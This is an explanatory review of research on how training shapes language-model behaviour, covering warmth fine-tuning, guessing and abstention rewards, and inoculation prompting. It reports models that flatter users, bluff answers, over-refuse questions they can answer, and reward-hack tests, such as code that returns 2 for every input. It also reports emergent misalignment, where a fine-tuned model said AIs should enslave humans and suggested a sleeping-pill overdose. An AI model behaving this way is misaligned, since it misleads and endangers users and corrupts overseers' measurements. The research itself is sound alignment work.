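Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread of the goblins in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on responses that mentioned goblins, with one system prompt per training run. Then they counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others.

How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 percent under others. But when the researchers trained a model under prompts that gave it a distinct persona, the rates were 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others. The habit also stayed mostly confined to the training prompt when that prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's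 Nerdy prompt.

Taken alone, that result would cast doubt on OpenAI's explanation. The researchers then tried training the model on goblins with no system prompt before training it under the persona prompts. After both stages, it mentioned goblins in 72.8 percent of responses under the training prompt and 68.0 percent under others.

Much of that 68.0 percent came from the first stage, which alone produced a rate of 46.4 percent. But the persona training added 21.6 percentage points in settings where it had produced almost no goblins without the first stage. A model's earlier training can therefore affect how far a new habit spreads. This fits OpenAI's account of reused outputs, since goblins in general fine-tuning data could have made the effects of later Nerdy training spread more widely.

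To explain the results, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every setting. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to this default changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual prompt has a more local effect. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits trained under prompts that moved it further tended to be more confined, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

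They also tested a remedy, a KL penalty for changing the model's responses when it has no system prompt. In Qwen, training under the "helpful assistant" prompt with this penalty cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0 percent. A developer could use this penalty without knowing in advance which habit would spread, so OpenAI could have used it even though it didn't know it was rewarding goblins.

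The experiment used far smaller models than ChatGPT, taught them to mention goblins by imitation instead of RL, and included a goblin in every training example. Its rates therefore can't be used to estimate how much a slight preference in a reward would spread in a commercial model.

### Training models to be warmer

OpenAI's update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it what happens when a developer changes only a chatbot's manner. An experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, came closer to isolating this. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer style without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. The rewritten responses contained more empathy, informal language and validation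 of the user's feelings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on these responses. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.

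The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling or an attitude towards the chatbot, and others suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
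| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models thus did worst where a tactful person might also hesitate to correct someone. The researchers' summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

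Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest of the five models, whose MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. A developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the other four had changed only in tone.

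Ibrahim and colleagues don't know exactly which features of a task trigger the errors. The format may be part of the reason, because the errors appeared when the model answered in its own words, and a multiple-choice question leaves little room for tact. The researchers had also rewritten the medical exam questions to sound like someone asking about a relative.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible. They had the responses in the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional, then fine-tuned three of the models on them. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

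In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers ran this control on only two models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The later version added GPT-4o, which made the control broader but the warm and cold versions slightly less comparable, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service hides some of the settings and the cold GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one. The open models had identical settings for both styles.

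Answer length explains little of the gap. Warm models gave shorter responses, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter responses contained slightly more errors. Even with length controlled for, warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than fine-tuning.

The cold control is good evidence that fine-tuning itself didn't cause the errors, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of warmth. Directness and brevity may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to emotion. The rewriting may also have introduced errors or made claims vaguer, and the researchers compared only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

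If the rewriting did preserve the facts, the models became less accurate even though their training examples didn't teach inaccuracy. In the weighted sum, by contrast, a reward directly favours one response over another. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so human writing links warmth with avoiding disagreement. Training a model to be warm could then also make it more likely to avoid disagreement. Another possibility is that earlier training on human preferences had already taught the models to put harmony before correctness.

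### How far company post-mortems establish cause

The warmth experiment makes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update more believable, because GPT-4o itself became less accurate after training for a friendlier style. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train on thumbs-up ratings, so they can't show that those ratings caused the flattery in April 2025.

OpenAI gives little evidence on that point. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't publish the weights of its rewards, a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, or the result of training the same model without the new signal. The withdrawal confirms that something in the update was responsible, but OpenAI withdrew all of the changes together, so it doesn't show which ones. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy. If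 so, the update made an existing fault worse.

It is also unclear from OpenAI's two explanations what was new in the April update. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it trains its models, but in the second it said the update had added a reward based on those ratings. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the company doesn't explain whether it had.

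The goblin investigation is stronger because OpenAI compared rewards for the same tasks and tracked the habit through training with and without the prompt. It still lacks a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but removing a prompt that produced two-thirds of them would have reduced them whatever the reward's effect. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so the results won't show how much the reward alone contributed.

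The habit also seems to be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, found "gremlin" in its writer's chats with GPT-4o from November 2024, and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025 that probably used the same model. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started earlier. If so, the Nerdy reward probably amplified a habit the models already had. That would explain why the words later became more common, but not why the models first used them.

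Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps because they don't have OpenAI's reward signals or training data, and the flattering version of GPT-4o was available for only a few days. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether.

OpenAI could run the missing experiment by retraining the model several times with different combinations of the changes, but it might not find a single change that was responsible. In the earlier example with three changes worth 0.02 each, flattery wins only when all three are present. Testing each change alone would therefore suggest that none of them caused the flattery, while removing each one in turn would suggest that they all did.

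## Exam-style marking: whether wrong answers cost anything

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this marking teaches models to guess, which leads them to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

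Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of such errors to the text-prediction stage of training, not to marking. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, and their argument about marking is meant to explain why this often doesn't happen.

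### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, answering earns *q* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering becomes

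*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but that penalty would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table gives the expected score for answering under four penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
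| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, then answering raises a system's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50 and about 99 percent.

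Even a model that follows the rule perfectly gives up some right answers. A model facing a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer should decline all 100 questions in a set if it has a 70 percent chance of being right on each. It then loses about 70 right answers to avoid about 30 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies from one use to another.

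Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test's instructions to include its threshold, as in some human exams with negative marking. They also want established tests to adopt the penalties, because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing.

### What the usual tests reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. The tenth, WildBench, used a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Four of the ten used language models for grading, and such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly raises the score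 a model can expect from bluffing.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. A benchmark doesn't train a model by itself, but developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, and reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers commonly uses the same right-or-wrong marking as its reward.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores in the last three rows are calculated from the percentages.

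| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the other model ahead. With a penalty of 3 points, both models would have scored higher by leaving the whole test blank, because even the more cautious one was right on only 46 percent of the questions it answered.

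The two models differ in many ways besides how their developers marked them, so the comparison shows how much an accuracy score can hide but not what caused the guessing. Newer training methods also don't always produce more guessing. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. Experiments that change only the reward are better evidence of how marking affects guessing.

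### Rewarding accurate confidence

One way to discourage bluffing is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence.

Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the model reports 90 percent confidence, it scores 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9²), or −0.27, on average. If it reports 30 percent, it averages 0.09. An honest report on an answer with probability *p* scores *p*² on average, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting that answer's true chance of being right. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

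Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
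| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A calibration error of 0.37 at 63 percent accuracy is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. The added term removed nearly all of that overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one point. Because the model never abstained, the error rate rose by the same amount, from 37.0 to 37.9 percent. Users still got about as many wrong answers, but each answer came with a number that gave some indication of its reliability.

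The other drawback was longer responses, which averaged 249 tokens instead of 92 because the model also wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Telling it to skip the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty left its error at 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

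Results in mathematics were similar. Adding the confidence term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7 percent compared with 72.9 percent without it. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell from 47.8 percent before any training to 43.8 percent.

### A separate mark for "I don't know"

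*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for a model that could abstain. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-valued reward also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the three-valued reward gave 0.

Training used GRPO. If a group of responses to one prompt contains only a wrong answer and an "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both −1, so neither becomes more likely. The three-valued reward makes the abstention more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, the right answer still scores highest.

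The researchers trained two models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These figures are averages over the four sets. The abstention rate is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B, from memory | Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
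| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | Two-valued | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Before training, 8 to 16 percent of the models' responses were "I don't know", so the two-valued reward removed an existing behavior. This is good evidence for the argument about guessing, because the data and the training method stayed the same.

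The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the error rate by 29 to 58 points. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the rise in abstentions suggests that the models would have answered only about 12 to 22 percent of the newly declined questions correctly. That is well below the 50 percent threshold that a penalty of 1 implies, so on average they declined the right questions. But a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank all four of these models below their counterparts that guess.

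### Penalties that made little difference

A user might accept 50 percent confidence for a quiz but want 90 percent for a legal question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model to work at any confidence threshold. Each training prompt included a random threshold *t*, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). After training, the model's refusal and error rates barely changed with the threshold.

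He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty, just as it can cancel the weight of a style reward. In a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, the adjusted rewards are −1, −1, +1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare and became rarer during training.

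He and colleagues dropped the division and trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA, and the model then followed the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19 to 49 percent and accuracy among the answered questions from about 68 to 81 percent. Multiplying those averages suggests that right answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 percent of all questions, and wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10 percent. When the researchers put the division back, the model's behavior no longer varied with the threshold.

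The researchers also varied the overall size of the rewards. At a threshold of 0.9, one version gave 1 point for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, and another gave 0.1 and −0.9. In theory, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. In training, the model learned to distinguish thresholds early with the larger rewards, but its abstention rate swung sharply. It didn't learn to distinguish them with the smaller rewards. The researchers settled on starting with large rewards and gradually shrinking them.

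The size of the penalty for wrong answers determined whether the model learned when to abstain, but accuracy with abstention switched off stayed broadly the same at every size. A developer who tested only accuracy would have concluded that the penalty hardly mattered.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

A common objection to penalties is that they make models refuse too much. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, penalizing wrong answers enough that answering everything lost points on average. They then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training.

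In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer one of these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model could still solve them, since it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

Penalties on the hard questions lowered the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median for the easy ones stayed at 1.000.

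A KL penalty did not stop the model from learning never to answer. If the original model answers 88 percent of the time, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a typical weight of 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.02 points. The pull back towards answering is also proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the current probability of answering, so it fades as *P* approaches zero.

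When a model with a negative average score starts refusing every question, its training reward improves, because refusing everything scores zero. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this collapse into refusal lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to give an answer and a confidence report throughout training, and applying the confidence threshold for answering only after release. Their reward resembles Damani's but puts more weight on correctness. With equal weights, the expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model earns very little extra reward by improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che's method raised the share of questions the model would answer from 47 to about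 80 percent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent.

The collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues chose their mixture of questions to produce it, and their model made its decision in its first word, so refusals in ordinary prose may behave differently. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the penalty was only 1 and both models kept answering a substantial share of questions. Other ways of teaching abstention can lose more correct answers. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row. From memory, it was wrong about as often as the model with the three-valued reward (11.3 percent compared with 12.9) but right only about half as often (9.8 percent compared with 18.6).

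*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a remedy for AI systems that search for information. It sets each question's reward for refusing according to how often the model could already answer that question, and adjusts the reward if refusals drift from the expected rate.

### Equal pay at the start, different behaviour at the end

Rewarding abstention, like penalising errors, can lead a model to stop trying to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that give *b* points for a response nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and *r* points for one that passes a check. If the model passes the check with probability *p*, an attempt earns *pr* on average, so the model should keep trying while *pr* exceeds *b*. One model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on 70 percent of the school mathematics problems it answered. If a right answer earns 1 point, giving more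 than about 0.70 for "I don't know" should therefore lead it to stop trying. In seven sets of experiments, including this one, no run with *pr* above *b* collapsed into unchecked responses.

The most revealing comparison used logic puzzles. One scheme rewarded a justified answer only if a program confirmed it. The other gave the reward at random, as often as the untrained model would have passed, so the two had the same expected value at the start. *pr* was set at 0.95 of *b*, slightly too low for honest attempts to earn more than bluffs. All four runs with the real check recovered after an early fall and gave the honest verdict on 68 to 85 percent of the relevant puzzles, while all four runs with random rewards ended in bluffing. The real check rewarded improvement, so *p* rose until honest attempts earned more than bluffs.

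Rewarding the checked response too heavily caused the opposite error. Two models had to judge whether programs were correct, and a claim that a program had a bug was rewarded only if the model supplied an input that exposed it. When *pr* was three times *b*, the models labelled only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs as correct.

### A format rule looser than the test

Marking schemes often cover layout as well as content. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with one reward for the right answer and another for format. The format reward required only that the response contain the tags marking the reasoning and the answer, while the final test allowed each tag to appear only once.

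Repeating a tag earned the same training reward as using it once, so training did not discourage repetition. The share of responses to 100 test questions that broke the stricter rule rose from 0.125 percent after 100 steps of GRPO to 2.75 percent after 2,000, 6.9 percent after 2,500 and 46.6 percent after 3,000. In the published examples, the arithmetic is right and only the layout is wrong. The training reward did not reflect these failures, and a developer who saw only the final score could have mistaken them for a loss of mathematical ability.

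Wang and colleagues propose a separate output layer that explores during training and is discarded afterwards. When they inserted repeated tags into some training responses, the ordinary model began to repeat tags, but the model with this layer didn't. Requiring a single set of tags during training would have been a more direct fix.

### Whether models know how confident to be

A threshold works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and critics of penalties doubt that it can. Kalai and colleagues reply that recognizing when it can't answer a question can be easier for a model than finding the answer, since a model that can't process Māori can still decline a question in Māori.

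Some evidence suggests that models hold information about correctness that their answers don't express. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a simple classifier could still identify the true verdict from the model's internal activity after the model had learned to bluff. Damani's results also show that training can turn such information into useful confidence reports, at least on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

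He and colleagues found the same weakness in a model that decides for itself when to abstain. They measured how far accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the requested threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For Qwen3-4B, the shortfall was zero on two sets of mathematics problems and 1 percentage point on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, it was 38 points, compared with 39 for a model trained with right-or-wrong marking. The new training roughly halved the points lost on that test because the model declined more questions, but if a user had asked for 90 percent reliability, accuracy would still have been far below that.

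## Training instructions: the same task described differently

A developer can keep every answer in a training set the same and still get a different model by changing the requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the response contained security flaws without mentioning them. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that roughly 20 percent of the resulting model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. Emergent misalignment is this kind of broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

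The researchers then rewrote the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. They left the responses unchanged, but the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers.

### What the controls rule out

The team compared four fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o:

| What users asked for in training | What the responses contained | Misaligned answers to neutral questions |
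| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary code | Code with undisclosed flaws | About 20% |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | Almost none |
| Harmful help | The help requested | Almost none |

The version trained on secure code shows that fine-tuning on code doesn't cause the problem by itself. The last version is "jailbroken", meaning it has learned to accept harmful requests. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the researchers, points out that the model trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests. A general loss of caution therefore doesn't explain its answers.

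Evans reports that the effect was substantially stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and that it also appeared in base models, which have learned only to predict text. But it needed varied data. The Decoder notes that models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment.

The 20 percent figure also depends on how the questions are worded. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose to 65 percent when the prompts contained reminders of coding. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational requests, which asked for insecure code for a security class, gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent in GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt. In GPT-4.1, at least,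 the educational wording hadn't entirely prevented the misalignment, which remained only in prompts that resembled the training data.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is a training method based on this discovery. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to each training prompt, fine-tunes the model on the same responses as before, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams described the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title.

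In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless example, rewriting the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally carries both habits into other conversations. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, GPT-4.1 later replied in English but often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals. Neither combination appeared in the training examples.

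They repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often it showed one trait without the other:

| Trait requested in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

These results come from tests with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." Without "Be concise," the 75 percent fell to 35 percent, so the outcome was quite sensitive to the test prompt. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less thoroughly.

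The team then used one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: the insecure code, a set of reward hacks, and a set of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The unpopular tastes also made models misaligned, even though nothing in that dataset was harmful. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in three models of 6.9 billion parameters.

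However, Tan's inoculated models still wrote insecure code. The instruction described malice in general, and it prevented that but not the specific behavior in the training data. A developer who tested only for alarming opinions would have thought the model was fixed, even though it would still have given insecure code to users who asked for programs.

### Code that passes only the given test

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, targeted the narrow habit itself. One of their training problems asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor and includes one test, which checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The training response is a function that returns 2 for every number. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on a dataset of only such hacks, then gave it new problems and checked each solution against the visible test and two hidden ones.

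Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts made the model hack less after training and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though none of the training solutions were correct. The researchers think the model learned from the hacks how to write correct syntax and follow a request, without learning to hack by default. When half of the training solutions were correct, all the instructions led to better results than the model had achieved before training. They also worked better than training without them and then asking for a general solution at test time.

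The method worked in three other settings, but its effect depended on small differences in wording. In one setting, users always proposed the right answer to a mathematics problem during training, and a small model learned to confirm even wrong answers. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

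### Why an instruction might prevent learning

Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction removes the pressure on the model to change. Fine-tuning makes each training response more probable, but changes the model less when the response is already probable. In a simple case with two possible responses, the size of the change is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of the training response. Suppose the training response is a hack, which the model would produce 1 percent of the time after an ordinary request and 90 percent of the time after an instruction to hack. This factor is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it.

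If this is right, the best inoculation prompts should be the ones that already produce the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations in that direction in four settings, ranging from 0.57 for reward hacking and sycophancy to 0.90 for a bias in judging restaurant reviews. But none of their prompts made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, and several still worked well as inoculation when it was trained. They attribute this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions before training, which explains why the prompts had no effect at first but not why they worked later.

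Another explanation, from Evans, is that a helpful assistant would rarely write flawed code without a warning and a malicious one would do so more often, so training on such code makes the model a little more malicious at each step. The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of assistants are malicious, and that a malicious one hides a flaw in half of its programs while a good one does so in 1 percent. After seeing one program with a hidden flaw, an observer should raise the probability that its author is malicious from 1 percent to about 34 percent. If the user had asked for the flaw and both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, the probability should stay at 1 percent.

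The two explanations overlap, because a request for flawed code makes such code more likely and also gives an innocent reason for it. The results with unpopular tastes fit the second explanation better, since an instruction about malice prevented the misalignment that came from learning to like recorders, even though it didn't mention recorders. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had treated the odd tastes as a sign of malice, which the instruction then explained.

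The third, less encouraging explanation is that training may tie the behaviour to the instruction, so that the model behaves well only because the instruction is missing. Researchers call this conditionalisation. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with goblins, habits learned under a distinctive persona prompt mostly stayed with that prompt.

The content of the instruction matters, so conditionalisation can't be the full explanation. If it were, any fixed sentence should work. Tan and colleagues tested this with two nearly identical prompts, one describing a model whose code often has subtle errors and the other a model whose users often ask for code. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions, such as one against writing in C#, worked much worse than requests to hack.

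Tan's team ran an even better test, which kept the instruction the same but changed what the model had learned to associate with it. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers that followed "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too. "You are Alice" limited the spread of German only if the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice. This is strong evidence for the first explanation, though a similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

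### How much the prompt merely hides

These controls show that the content of the instruction matters, but they don't rule out conditionalisation as part of the effect. Dubiński and colleagues cite concurrent work that examined this possible confound by repeating several of the Tan and Wichers experiments in small models. In some settings, a fixed but irrelevant training prompt also weakened the traits in the data. Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next often brought the unwanted trait back. Even switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing lowered emergent misalignment. In the Spanish experiment, however, irrelevant prompts didn't suppress either trait.

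Some of the improvement in the original papers may therefore have come from testing the models under different conditions than they were trained in. Nobody has measured how much, and it seems to depend on the setting. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that relevant prompts worked better than placebo prompts, and that some of the protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt. Conditionalisation alone would not produce either result. The most plausible reading is that inoculation does limit what a model learns, but it looks more effective than it is when tests omit the training prompt.

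Dubiński and colleagues show that such tests can miss misalignment that other system prompts trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with several other system prompts. Some innocuous prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

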